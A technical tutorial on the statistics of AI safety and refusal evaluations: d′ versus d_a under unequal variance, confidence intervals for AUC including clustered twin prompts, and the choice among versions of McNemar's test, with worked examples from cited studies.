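The most useful figures to publish are the raw counts of harmful and benign prompts and how many of each the model flagged. A reader who knows that the model flagged 24 of 25 harmful prompts and 0 of 25 benign ones can compute Wilson intervals for both rates, apply either correction and see how close the model came to the ceiling, none of which is possible from a d′ of 3.6 alone. A report that gives d′ should also name the correction and state whether it changed every rate or only those of 0 and 1.

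Miller's exact method is the best choice for a confidence interval around d′ in small tests. The upper limit, found by trying different values of the true d′, is the value at which a score at or below the observed one has a 2.5% probability. The lower limit is the value at which a score at or above the observed one has that same probability. The calculation requires an assumption about the criterion, which one can set to its estimated value, and a convention for perfect scores. Miller advises repeating it under different conventions to check that the limits do not depend on them. Suero and colleagues have published R code for the exact variance, but not for the full search.

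The bootstrap, a popular alternative, repeatedly draws a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates d′ each time. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If each harmful prompt has a benign twin, each draw should take a whole pair to preserve the link between them.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) is an example of full reporting. It measures whether models give way when a user disputes an answer. A hit is giving way when the user is right, and a false alarm is giving way when the user is wrong. The paper reports H, F, d′ and c with bootstrap intervals for every model and type of pressure. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro had a d′ of 1.72 (1.39 to 2.15) and a c of 0.73 (0.56 to 0.94). When they simply persisted, d′ was again 1.72 (1.44 to 2.08), but c was −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.09). The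 model gave way far more readily to persistence, and the two intervals for c do not overlap. There was no sign of a change in discernment, though the intervals for d′ are wide enough that a difference remains possible.

But bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals did about as badly as normal-approximation intervals, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. The problem is worst for rare events, since a resample can contain only what happened in the original test. With neutral wording, GPT-6 Luna Pro wrongly gave way at a rate of 0.007, which matches 1 case in 150. The bootstrap interval ends at 0.020, while a Wilson interval for 1 in 150 extends to 0.037. If a model makes no errors, every resample has none either, and the bootstrap interval for d′ shrinks to a single point at its maximum value.

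When a model makes no errors, it is better to report a lower limit for d′. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 8 flags on 8 harmful prompts starts at 0.63, and the interval for 0 flags on 20 benign prompts ends at 0.17. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold in at least 95% of tests, and together they imply a d′ of at least 1.3. For a model that makes no errors on 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts, the same calculation gives a d′ of at least 4.3.

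## When a change in caution looks like a change in discernment

The measure d′ separates discernment from caution only if the evidence for harmful prompts and the evidence for benign prompts have equal spread. When this equal-variance assumption is false, a model's d′ can change even if only its threshold has moved.

Suppose a model's evidence of harm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on benign prompts, and a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on harmful ones. (Harmful prompts might vary more because some are blatant and others subtle.) With an unlimited supply of prompts, an evaluator would get these results at two thresholds, or cut-offs:

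| Cut-off | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.67 | −1.50 | 2.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.33 | −0.50 | 1.83 | −0.42 |

The bell curves are the same in both rows, so discernment is the same, but d′ is 15% lower in the second row. If a new system prompt had lowered the cut-off, the evaluator would probably conclude that it had also damaged the model's judgement.

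Lowering the cut-off by 1 moves it one standard deviation along the benign curve but only two thirds of a standard deviation along the wider harmful curve. So z(F) rises by 1 while z(H) rises by 0.67, and d′ falls by 0.33. If the two curves had equal spreads, z(F) and z(H) would rise by the same amount and d′ would not change.

When harmful evidence varies more, d′ is therefore too high for models that seldom flag and too low for models that flag readily. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) plot this example alongside weaker observers in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*. If the harmful mean is only 0.5, a model with a cut-off of −1 flags 84% of both harmful and benign prompts, so its d′ is 0. At a cut-off of 1.5, the same model would flag 25% of harmful prompts and 7% of benign ones, so it has some discernment.

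Subtracting F from H is no more reliable. In the table, H − F falls from 0.68 to 0.60. Moving the threshold can also change H − F when the spreads are equal. The earlier model with a d′ of 2.56 has an H − F of 0.80 with a central threshold and 0.74 with a threshold half a standard deviation to either side. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, has the same flaw because it is H − F on a different scale.

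### Why more data makes the error worse

A larger test does not help, because 2.17 and 1.83 are the true values of d′ at the two cut-offs, not accidents of sampling. More prompts measure each value more precisely, which makes a significant difference between them more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests the model at each cut-off on a separate set of pairs and compares the two values of d′ at the 0.05 level. The standard-error formula from the previous section gives roughly these chances of a significant difference:

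| Pairs at each cut-off | Chance of a significant difference in d′ |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 8% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 400 | 54% |
| 1,600 | 99% |

In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008) studied the same problem in simulated psychology experiments. They generated each participant's evidence once and applied two criteria to it, so the two conditions differed only in caution. They calculated d′, percent correct and other common measures for each condition and ran a t-test across participants. A sound measure should show a significant difference in 5% of such experiments. When a measure's assumptions did not match the simulated evidence, the rate was typically above 20%, and it reached 100% as the numbers of participants and trials grew.

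Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein repeated this work on a larger scale in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings. For d′, the false-positive rate was about 5% when the spreads were equal. When they were unequal, it reached 100% with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, though it was sometimes 98% or 99% if the shift in criterion was very small. Anyone who repeated one of these experiments would find the same false difference.

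A study that treated 100 language models as its participants and tested each under a strict and a lenient system prompt could find a highly significant change in d′ even if no model's discernment had changed.

### Replacing d′ with d_a

Levi and colleagues propose a measure called d_a ("d-sub-a"), which dates from the 1970s and allows the two spreads to differ. It is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

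d_a = (mean_harmful − mean_benign) / √((SD_harmful² + SD_benign²)/2)

In the example, d_a is 2.5/√((2.25 + 1)/2) = 1.96. The cut-off does not appear in the formula, so moving it does not change d_a. When the standard deviations are equal, d_a equals d′.

Evaluators observe H and F instead of the curves themselves, so in practice they use an equivalent formula:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

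Here s is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. To estimate it, the evaluator plots z(H) against z(F) for several operating points of the same model. This plot is the z-transformed ROC, or z-ROC. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves, the points lie on a straight line with slope s. In the example, z(H) rises by 0.67 when z(F) rises by 1, so s is 0.67 and the square root is 1.177. The two cut-offs then give the same result:

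1.177 × (0.67 + 0.67 × 1.5) = 1.96

1.177 × (1.33 + 0.67 × 0.5) = 1.96

Calculating d_a requires additional operating points because a single point does not determine the slope. Two points always lie on some line, so they cannot show whether discernment changed between them. Levi and colleagues require at least three operating points.

Psychologists usually get multiple operating points from confidence ratings. A participant rates each item from 1 (surely new) to 6 (surely old), and the researcher counts only the 6s as positive, then the 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives five operating points from one test. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to rate the harm in each prompt, or use the probability the model assigns to the answer "harmful". Refusals give fewer points, with only two per model even in XSTest, which separates full from partial refusals.

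In the simulations, d_a kept the false-positive rate near 5% when the evidence followed bell curves, whether their spreads were equal or unequal. It did worse when the evidence did not follow bell curves, and when there were many participants with few trials each. With 100 participants and 64 trials per condition, the rate was about 10%, because each participant's slope was estimated from too little data.

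Levi and colleagues then tested the measures on 960 people, who memorized words and later tried to recognize them in a longer list. Half the words in the list were always old, meaning that participants had memorized them, but participants heard that about 30% would be old in one test and about 70% in the other. Their share of "old" answers rose from 41% to 60%. Participants memorized the words under the same conditions for both tests, so any measured difference in memory would be a false positive. The average slope was 0.80. The researchers randomly divided the participants into experiments of various sizes 5,000 times and counted the significant differences.

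| Participants per experiment | d′ | H − F | d_a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 51.8% | 8.9% |
| 192 | 79.0% | 85.5% | 14.6% |

This is strong evidence against using d′ to compare conditions that differ in caution, at least for human memory. The case for d_a is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because its false-positive rate of 14.6% is almost three times the intended rate. The estimated slopes are slightly wrong, and a large enough experiment detects the resulting error. For experiments with about 100 participants, Levi and colleagues suggest using a significance level of 0.025 or running more trials per person.

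The choice of measure also affects the size of the score. In 11 datasets of people trying to detect a visual target, Miyoshi and colleagues found an average d′ of 1.85 and an average d_a of 1.43. The gap was larger for people with stricter criteria, as the theory predicts when targets produce more variable evidence.

### Evidence from language models

The two most relevant studies of language models do not involve harmful requests, so they show that the problem is plausible for harmful-benign tests but not how large it is.

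In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked three small open models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word.) The "signal" was a correct answer and the "noise" an incorrect one. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. The study therefore measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

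The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which suggests that the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones. At a temperature of 1, the slopes were 0.54 to 0.63 for the two instruction-tuned models, and 0.78 and 0.84 for the one without that tuning. If refusals have slopes like these, d′ would be more misleading for chat models than for human memory.

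But the evidence may not follow bell curves at all. Cacioli also estimated s by fitting both curves directly. For the model without instruction training, that gave 1.17 on one question set, where the z-ROC slope was 0.78. With true bell curves the two estimates should agree, and d_a relies on bell curves as much as d′ does. (The paper also prints the d_a formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F). In the worked example, that version would give 2.29 and 1.63 instead of 1.96 both times.)

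Cacioli predicted that temperature would shift the criterion without changing discernment. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 did increase c, but it also increased AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. The higher AUC did not reflect greater knowledge. On one question set, the accuracy of the model without instruction training fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answers a model gives as well as how probable they are, so runs at different temperatures are not operating points on a single curve. A conservative system prompt also failed to move only the criterion, shifting c by at most 0.11 and lowering d_a by 0.11 to 0.25.

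*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026) avoids the need for confidence ratings by grading the evidence in the questions themselves. The questions in its test, FlipAct, are about whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation. A rule sets how many steps each situation is from normal and scores each tool by how many steps closer to normal it brings the situation. For example, a very dry room is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, so the right answer is yes. A dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps from normal, so it scores −3.

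The researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's rate of yes answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (score − τ)))

The slope, a, measures discernment, since a model that distinguishes good actions from bad ones goes quickly from answering mostly no to answering mostly yes as the score rises. The crossing point, τ, measures caution and is the score at which the curve reaches one half. Because the scores come from a rule, zero means the same thing for every model. However, the curve also assumes equal spread, since a single slope implies that a model's judgement is equally noisy at every score.

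Across 44 open models, the grading added little. The rate of yes answers typically jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and no model reliably answered yes more often at +3 than at +1. τ gave almost the same information as c divided by d′, with a correlation of 0.999. This creates the opposite confusion, in which better discernment looks like a change in caution. Under the paper's fitted relation, raising d′ from 1 to 2 while c stays at 0.5 lowers τ from about 1.5 to about 0.7.

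The same study found that caution can change with little change in discernment. The researchers altered four models' internal activations to make the models readier to act, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. On outside tests of when to act, c shifted in the expected direction every time, while AUC changed by less than 0.02 wherever they could measure it. On one of those tests, d′ stayed within 20% of its starting value for all four models. That limit is loose, because the spurious drop in the worked example was only 15%.

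Using FlipAct's method on harmful requests would require a defensible rule for scoring how harmful each request is. A scoring rule is much harder to write for political manipulation than for the humidity of a room.

### When plain d′ is good enough

The main argument for d′ is that it needs only one yes-or-no response per prompt, which is all many refusal tests record. It also doesn't require estimating a slope. When the true spreads were equal, d′ gave fewer false positives than d_a in most of Levi and colleagues' simulations.

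The error in d′ is small when models have similar criteria. For two operating points with the same discernment, the spurious difference in d′ is (1 − s) times the difference in z(F). With a slope s of 0.8 and false-alarm rates of 10% and 15%, the spurious difference is 0.05. The standard error of d′ in a 25-pair test is about ten times as large, so sampling error matters more at that size.

An evaluator who hasn't measured the slope s can still calculate d_a for several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for the XSTest results from the first section, which concern harmful requests. The slopes of 0.8 and 0.6 are assumptions taken from studies of human memory and from Cacioli's factual questions.

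| Model | c | s = 1 (d′) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | −0.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | −1.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 without a system prompt have similar criteria, and GPT-4 leads by 0.3 to 0.4 whichever slope is right. Its lead over Llama 2 with the original system prompt depends much more on the slope, shrinking from 0.6 to 0.1. That system prompt slightly harms Llama 2's discernment by d′, makes no difference with a slope of 0.8, and helps with a slope of 0.6. For Mistral 7B, the guardrail prompt improves discernment in every column, and d′ gives the smallest estimate of the improvement.

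Comparisons of system prompts are especially prone to this error, because system prompts are often meant to change how readily a model refuses. Graded harm scores are worth the extra effort in these comparisons, whether the evaluator uses them to calculate d_a or AUC. With twins, the evaluator can also show the model both twins and ask which one involves wrongdoing. Miyoshi and colleagues note that equal variance is a safer assumption in tasks that compare two alternatives, because the comparison largely cancels the difference in spread. However, this task tests the model's verdicts, and a model that always picks the harmful twin may still help with it.

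## Confidence intervals for AUC

AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it is still an estimate from a sample of prompts. Its confidence interval takes more work to compute than one for a hit rate, because each prompt appears in many comparisons.

### Where graded scores come from

The simplest graded score is a stated rating, which an evaluator gets by asking the model how harmful a prompt is on a scale of, say, 1 to 5. Token probabilities give a finer score. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses these probabilities to score each prompt by log P(unsafe) − log P(safe) for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe". For ordinary chat models, the paper uses the total probability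 that the reply will begin with one of eight refusal openers, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately".

A third option is to run each prompt several times and score it by the share of runs in which the model flags it. Ten runs allow only eleven different scores, so ties are common, and a share based on so few runs is noisy.

AUC is calculated by comparing the score of every harmful prompt with the score of every benign one, counting a tie as half a win. Only the order of the scores matters, so taking their logarithms doesn't change the AUC, and models that give ratings from 1 to 5 can be compared by AUC with models that give log-probabilities.

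### One set of answers, several AUCs

Two AUCs for the same model can differ if researchers calculate them differently. The earlier example of a model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 had an AUC of 0.90 from its flags and 0.965 from its d′. The gap comes from how the two methods treat ties. With flags as the only scores, the harmful prompt scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comparisons and lower in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The other 18% are ties, which count as half and add 0.09. Under the Gaussian model (the two bell curves), a finer score would break about 86% of those ties in favour of the harmful prompt.

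The same effect appears in real medical ratings. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, analysed one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale. Comparing every abnormal image with every normal one gives an AUC of 0.893, and fitting a bell curve to each group gives 0.911. Treating the top two ratings as "yes" and the rest as "no" lowers the AUC to 0.82.

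A paper that reports an AUC should therefore state what the scores were and whether the AUC was calculated by counting or from a fitted curve. Differences of this size can reverse a ranking of models.

### The harmful twin against its own benign twin

The choice of benign prompts can matter even more. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on five open models. The probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful requests came from a standard list and the benign ones from XSTest. On 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a benign request on the same topic, the same probes had AUCs of only 0.70 to 0.86.

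Most of the comparisons in an AUC are between prompts on different topics. The within-pair win rate, which holds the topic constant, is the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher than its benign twin, with ties again counting as half.

| Model | AUC | Pairs in the right order | Within-pair win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 58 of 70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 62 of 70 | 0.89 |
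| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 65 of 70 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.82 | 65 of 70 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.86 | 65 of 70 | 0.93 |

The win rate is higher than the AUC for all five models, as expected if some topics raise the scores of both twins. The win rate is the better evidence that a score responds to wrongdoing as well as to topic. But a high win rate does not make a score usable as a filter. At the threshold Schwarz set on the standard requests, the Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful twins and 69 of the 70 benign ones.

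The win rate is a proportion of pairs, so the Wilson interval applies. For 58 wins in 70 pairs, it runs from 0.72 to 0.90. The win rate is less precise than an AUC computed from separate ratings, because each prompt enters only one comparison. Hanley and McNeil estimated that a reader would have to judge about 100 pairs, or 200 images, to measure accuracy as precisely as the 109 separate ratings did.

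### The Hanley-McNeil interval

A test with 25 harmful and 25 benign prompts yields 625 comparisons, but they are far from independent. If one benign prompt happens to get a very high score, it spoils up to 25 comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil's formula allows for this. With A for the AUC:

variance of A ≈ [A(1 − A) + (N_harmful − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N_benign − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (N_harmful × N_benign)

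Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful prompts both outscore the same benign prompt. Q₂ is the probability that one harmful prompt outscores two random benign ones. If comparisons that share a prompt were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A² and the last two terms would be zero, leaving the variance of a proportion.

Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the shapes of the two score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape makes little difference to the result. They therefore suggest the values for exponential distributions, which depend on A alone:

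Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For A = 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. With 25 prompts per side, the variance is [0.0475 + 24 × 0.0023 + 24 × 0.0231] / 625 = 0.00105, and the standard error is 0.032. The 95% interval, 0.95 ± 0.064, runs from 0.89 to 1.01, although no AUC can exceed 1. With 200 prompts per side, the standard error is 0.011 and the interval runs from 0.93 to 0.97.

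Shared prompts account for 93% of the variance in the smaller test. Its 625 comparisons are worth only about 45 independent ones.

### DeLong's method

The formula above needs only the AUC and the numbers of prompts, so a reader can apply it to a published result. An evaluator with the individual scores can do better by estimating the variance from them, as DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, proposed. The method has three steps:

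1. For each harmful prompt, find the share of benign prompts that it outscores.
2. For each benign prompt, find the share of harmful prompts that outscore it.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of shares by N_harmful and the variance of the second by N_benign, then add the results.

In the first section's example, the harmful prompts scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the benign ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The share of benign prompts that each harmful prompt outscores is 1, 1 and 2/3, and the share of harmful prompts that outscore each benign prompt is 2/3, 1 and 1. Both sets of shares have a mean of 8/9, which is the AUC, and a variance of 0.037. The variance of the AUC is 0.037/3 + 0.037/3 = 0.025, so the standard error is 0.16. Treating the nine comparisons as independent would give a standard error of 0.10.

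*Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) compared the Hanley-McNeil and DeLong methods on simulated data. With continuous scores and at least 25 cases per group, the two methods gave similar and accurate standard errors. With ratings in four to eight categories, the Hanley-McNeil standard error was usually too large, and DeLong's was more accurate. DeLong's method is therefore the better choice for stated ratings.

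Its main advantage is in comparing two models on the same prompts. A confusing prompt tends to lower both AUCs, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. The evaluator accounts for this by subtracting one model's share from the other's for each prompt and applying the third step to these differences.

Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 on the same 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Their standard errors are about 0.016 and 0.023. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.028, and the gap of 0.05 would have a p-value of 0.07. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.01. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* warns that an analyst who ignores the correlation may miss a real difference.

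*Pinocchio* (2026), on estimating how likely a model's answers are to be right, compares AUCs with DeLong's test. It applies the test only to methods with scores on all 1,953 examples, which excludes two methods with scores on only some of them. Another approach is to resample the prompts and recalculate both AUCs each time. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a method of detecting false answers, and the method's advantage over one rival was significant in only three of six comparisons.

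### Small tests and AUCs near 1

The plain DeLong interval, A ± 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow when the sample is small and the AUC is high. In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) simulated tests with a true AUC of about 0.92. The nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 79% of the time with 10 cases per class, and 94% of the time with 100. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, reports AUCs for groups with as few as ten responses per class. It uses bootstrap intervals, which have a similar weakness.

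The logit interval is one of two simple alternatives that do better. It converts the AUC, A, to log-odds, ln(A/(1 − A)), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the limits back. The standard error of the log-odds is the standard error of the AUC divided by A(1 − A). The limits can never pass 0 or 1. For a high AUC, the interval extends further towards 0.5 than towards 1, which matches how such estimates vary.

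Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, propose the other. It treats the AUC as a simple proportion with a reduced sample size:

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1))

When the total number of harmful and benign prompts, n, is about 50, they recommend widening the interval by 1/(2n) at each end.

The table applies these methods to an observed AUC of 0.95. The logit column uses the Hanley-McNeil standard error.

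| Prompts per side | Hanley-McNeil | Logit | Modified Wald |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.89 to 1.01 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

In Kottas and colleagues' simulations with 20 cases per side and a true AUC of 0.9, the plain interval had 89% coverage. (They call it the Mann-Whitney interval, and Kampf and colleagues prove that it is identical to DeLong's.) The logit interval's coverage was about 95% to 96% in balanced tests where both groups' scores had equal spread. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also found coverage close to 95% for the logit interval with about 60 cases in total.

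The logit interval is a better default than the modified Wald interval for anyone who has the scores. Once widened, the modified Wald interval did about as well in small balanced tests, but its median coverage fell to 76–78% when one group was nine times the size of the other. It is most useful to a reader who has only a published AUC and the number of prompts.

Both methods may be unreliable when harmful scores vary more than benign ones. Kottas and colleagues found that coverage dropped well below 95% in that case. This is hard to reconcile with Cleves, who found accurate standard errors for groups of 25 or more even when one group's scores had twice the spread of the other's.

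The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable on small test sets. In *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015) simulated studies of five medical tests on 50 people, with a true AUC of 0.9 for each test. The ordinary bootstrap falsely showed at least one AUC above 0.9 in 7.8% of studies, when the intended rate was 2.5%. Their "wild" bootstrap keeps every case, multiplies its deviation from the group average by a random weight, and uses the results to replace the 1.96 in the logit interval. At the same true AUC, its error rate was between 2.2% and 2.9% in balanced studies of 50 to 200 people.

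Most of these methods fail when the AUC is 1, meaning that every harmful prompt scores higher than every benign one. All of DeLong's shares are then 1, so their variance is zero, and the logit of the AUC is infinite. Zapf and colleagues deal with this by changing one score to create a tie. With 25 prompts per side, the resulting logit interval starts at about 0.99, and so does the widened modified Wald interval.

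Both lower limits are too high. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, a score with a true AUC of 0.98 separates 25 harmful from 25 benign prompts perfectly in about 6% of tests. That probability falls to 2.5% at a true AUC of about 0.97, which makes 0.97 a more defensible lower limit. A Wilson interval that treats the 50 prompts as 50 trials gives an even more conservative limit of 0.93.

### Twins and paraphrases

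All the methods so far assume that the harmful and benign prompts are independent samples, but matched twins are not independent. An alarming topic raises the scores of both twins. The harmful twin then outscores more benign prompts than usual, but fewer harmful prompts outscore the benign twin. These two effects on the AUC partly cancel, so it varies less than DeLong's formula predicts.

The correction adds a covariance term to the formula. With N pairs, the variance of the AUC is the variance of the harmful prompts' shares, plus the variance of the benign prompts' shares, plus twice the covariance between twins' shares, all divided by N. In the three-pair example, the covariance is −0.019, which lowers the standard error from 0.16 to 0.11.

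Schwarz's results suggest that the effect can be large. For Llama's AUC of 0.70, he resampled whole pairs and got an interval of 0.65 to 0.76, while the Hanley-McNeil formula for 70 prompts per side gives 0.61 to 0.79. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the two methods give closer intervals, 0.81 to 0.91 and 0.80 to 0.92 respectively. The formula's approximations may explain some of the difference, but topic probably also matters more for Llama, whose AUC is 0.13 below its win rate, than for Qwen 2.5 32B, whose AUC is 0.07 below.

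Paraphrases have the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator writes four versions of every prompt in 25 pairs and gets an AUC of 0.95. Treating them as 100 independent prompts per side gives an interval from 0.92 to 0.98. If all four versions of a prompt always got the same score, the extra versions would add no information, and the interval should run from 0.89 to above 1, as it would for the original 25 pairs. Real paraphrases fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the naive figure, a factor known as the design effect. The effective sample size is then 100/2.5 = 40 prompts per side.

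Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's approach to such clustered data in 1997. Her method adds up the shares within each cluster and calculates the variance between clusters, which accounts for both kinds of dependence. In her simulations, tests that assumed independence found significant differences too often when responses within a cluster were correlated. In one of her examples, a single patient can supply both healthy and diseased arteries, much as a pair supplies both benign and harmful prompts. R code from the Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies the method to one AUC or to the difference between two.

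For an evaluator using this code, the cluster is the whole pair, including both twins and all their paraphrases. Resampling uses the same unit. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), for example, draws from 49 complete pairs, and when it compares two systems, it uses the same draws for both. With either method, the number of pairs determines how far to trust the interval, so 25 pairs with four paraphrases each are still a small test.

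## McNemar's test and other paired comparisons

Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts, and model A gets 92 right while model B gets 86 right. To judge whether A's lead could be luck, an evaluator needs to know how often the models fail on the same prompts, which the two totals do not show. A table of both models' answers does:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 82 | 10 |
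| A wrong | 4 | 4 |

On 86 of the 100 prompts, both models are right or both are wrong, so these prompts favour neither model. All the evidence about a difference is in the 14 discordant prompts, which split 10 to 4 and give a lead of (10 − 4)/100 = 0.06.

Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how often 14 tosses would split 10 to 4 or more unevenly. The chance of four or fewer heads is 0.09, and doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives a p-value of 0.18. Statisticians call this the exact test. The mid-p version gives the observed split only half its weight, which lowers the p-value to 0.12. The asymptotic version replaces the coin tosses with a normal curve. With b for the items that only A gets right and c for those that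 only B gets right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 6/√14 = 1.60

This gives a p-value of 0.11. A fourth version, with a "continuity correction", first subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c and gives 0.18.

A's lead is not significant under any version of the test. With the same proportions in 400 prompts, the discordant pairs would split 40 to 16, giving a z of 3.21 and an asymptotic p-value of about 0.001.

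### Why the totals are not enough

With scores of 92 and 86, b and c differ by six, but the number of discordant items could be anywhere from 6 to 22.

| Only A right | Only B right | Exact p | Mid-p | Asymptotic p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The same two accuracies may or may not differ significantly, depending on the discordant counts b and c. A table of accuracies doesn't show these counts, so a report should also give them.

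The top row is also the smallest result that can reach significance by the exact test. If five discordant items all favour A, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. The exact two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items, however many prompts the test has. (The mid-p version needs at least five, and the asymptotic version four.) If two strong models each miss one or two of 25 harmful prompts, they can disagree on at most four, so the exact test cannot find a significant difference between them.

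### Choosing a version

When the p-value is near 0.05, different versions of McNemar's test often lead to different conclusions. In an example from Fay (2020), *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, the discordant pairs split 9 to 2, and the p-value is 0.035 with the asymptotic version, 0.065 with the exact version and 0.070 with the continuity correction.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They calculated the probability of a significant result in each scenario by adding up the probabilities of all possible tables that would give one, rather than simulating. They also included an "unconditional" exact test, which considers every table with the same total number of pairs instead of only those with the same number of discordant pairs. The last column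 of the table below gives the number of pairs needed to detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, averaged over several settings. These averages are useful for comparing versions but not for planning a study.

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |
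| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 50 |

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p or unconditional test in any situation, and the asymptotic test when false-positive rates slightly above 5% are acceptable. They advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions, because both have average false-positive rates less than half the allowed 5% and miss real differences as a result. These averages give extra weight to success rates near 0 and 1, which Fagerland and colleagues consider untypical of medical studies. Safety tests often produce such rates, so the averages may be realistic for them.

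Evaluators of language models mostly use the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python model-comparison library that runs the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test otherwise. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the same rule, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction throughout. By contrast, the medical AI review *TRIAGE* notes that statisticians often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

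A test that rarely finds differences is cautious for a claim that a new model is better, but it is lenient for a claim that an update did no harm, because it makes "no significant difference" easier to obtain. The mid-p version of McNemar's test is a good default for both claims, and it takes one more subtraction than the exact test.

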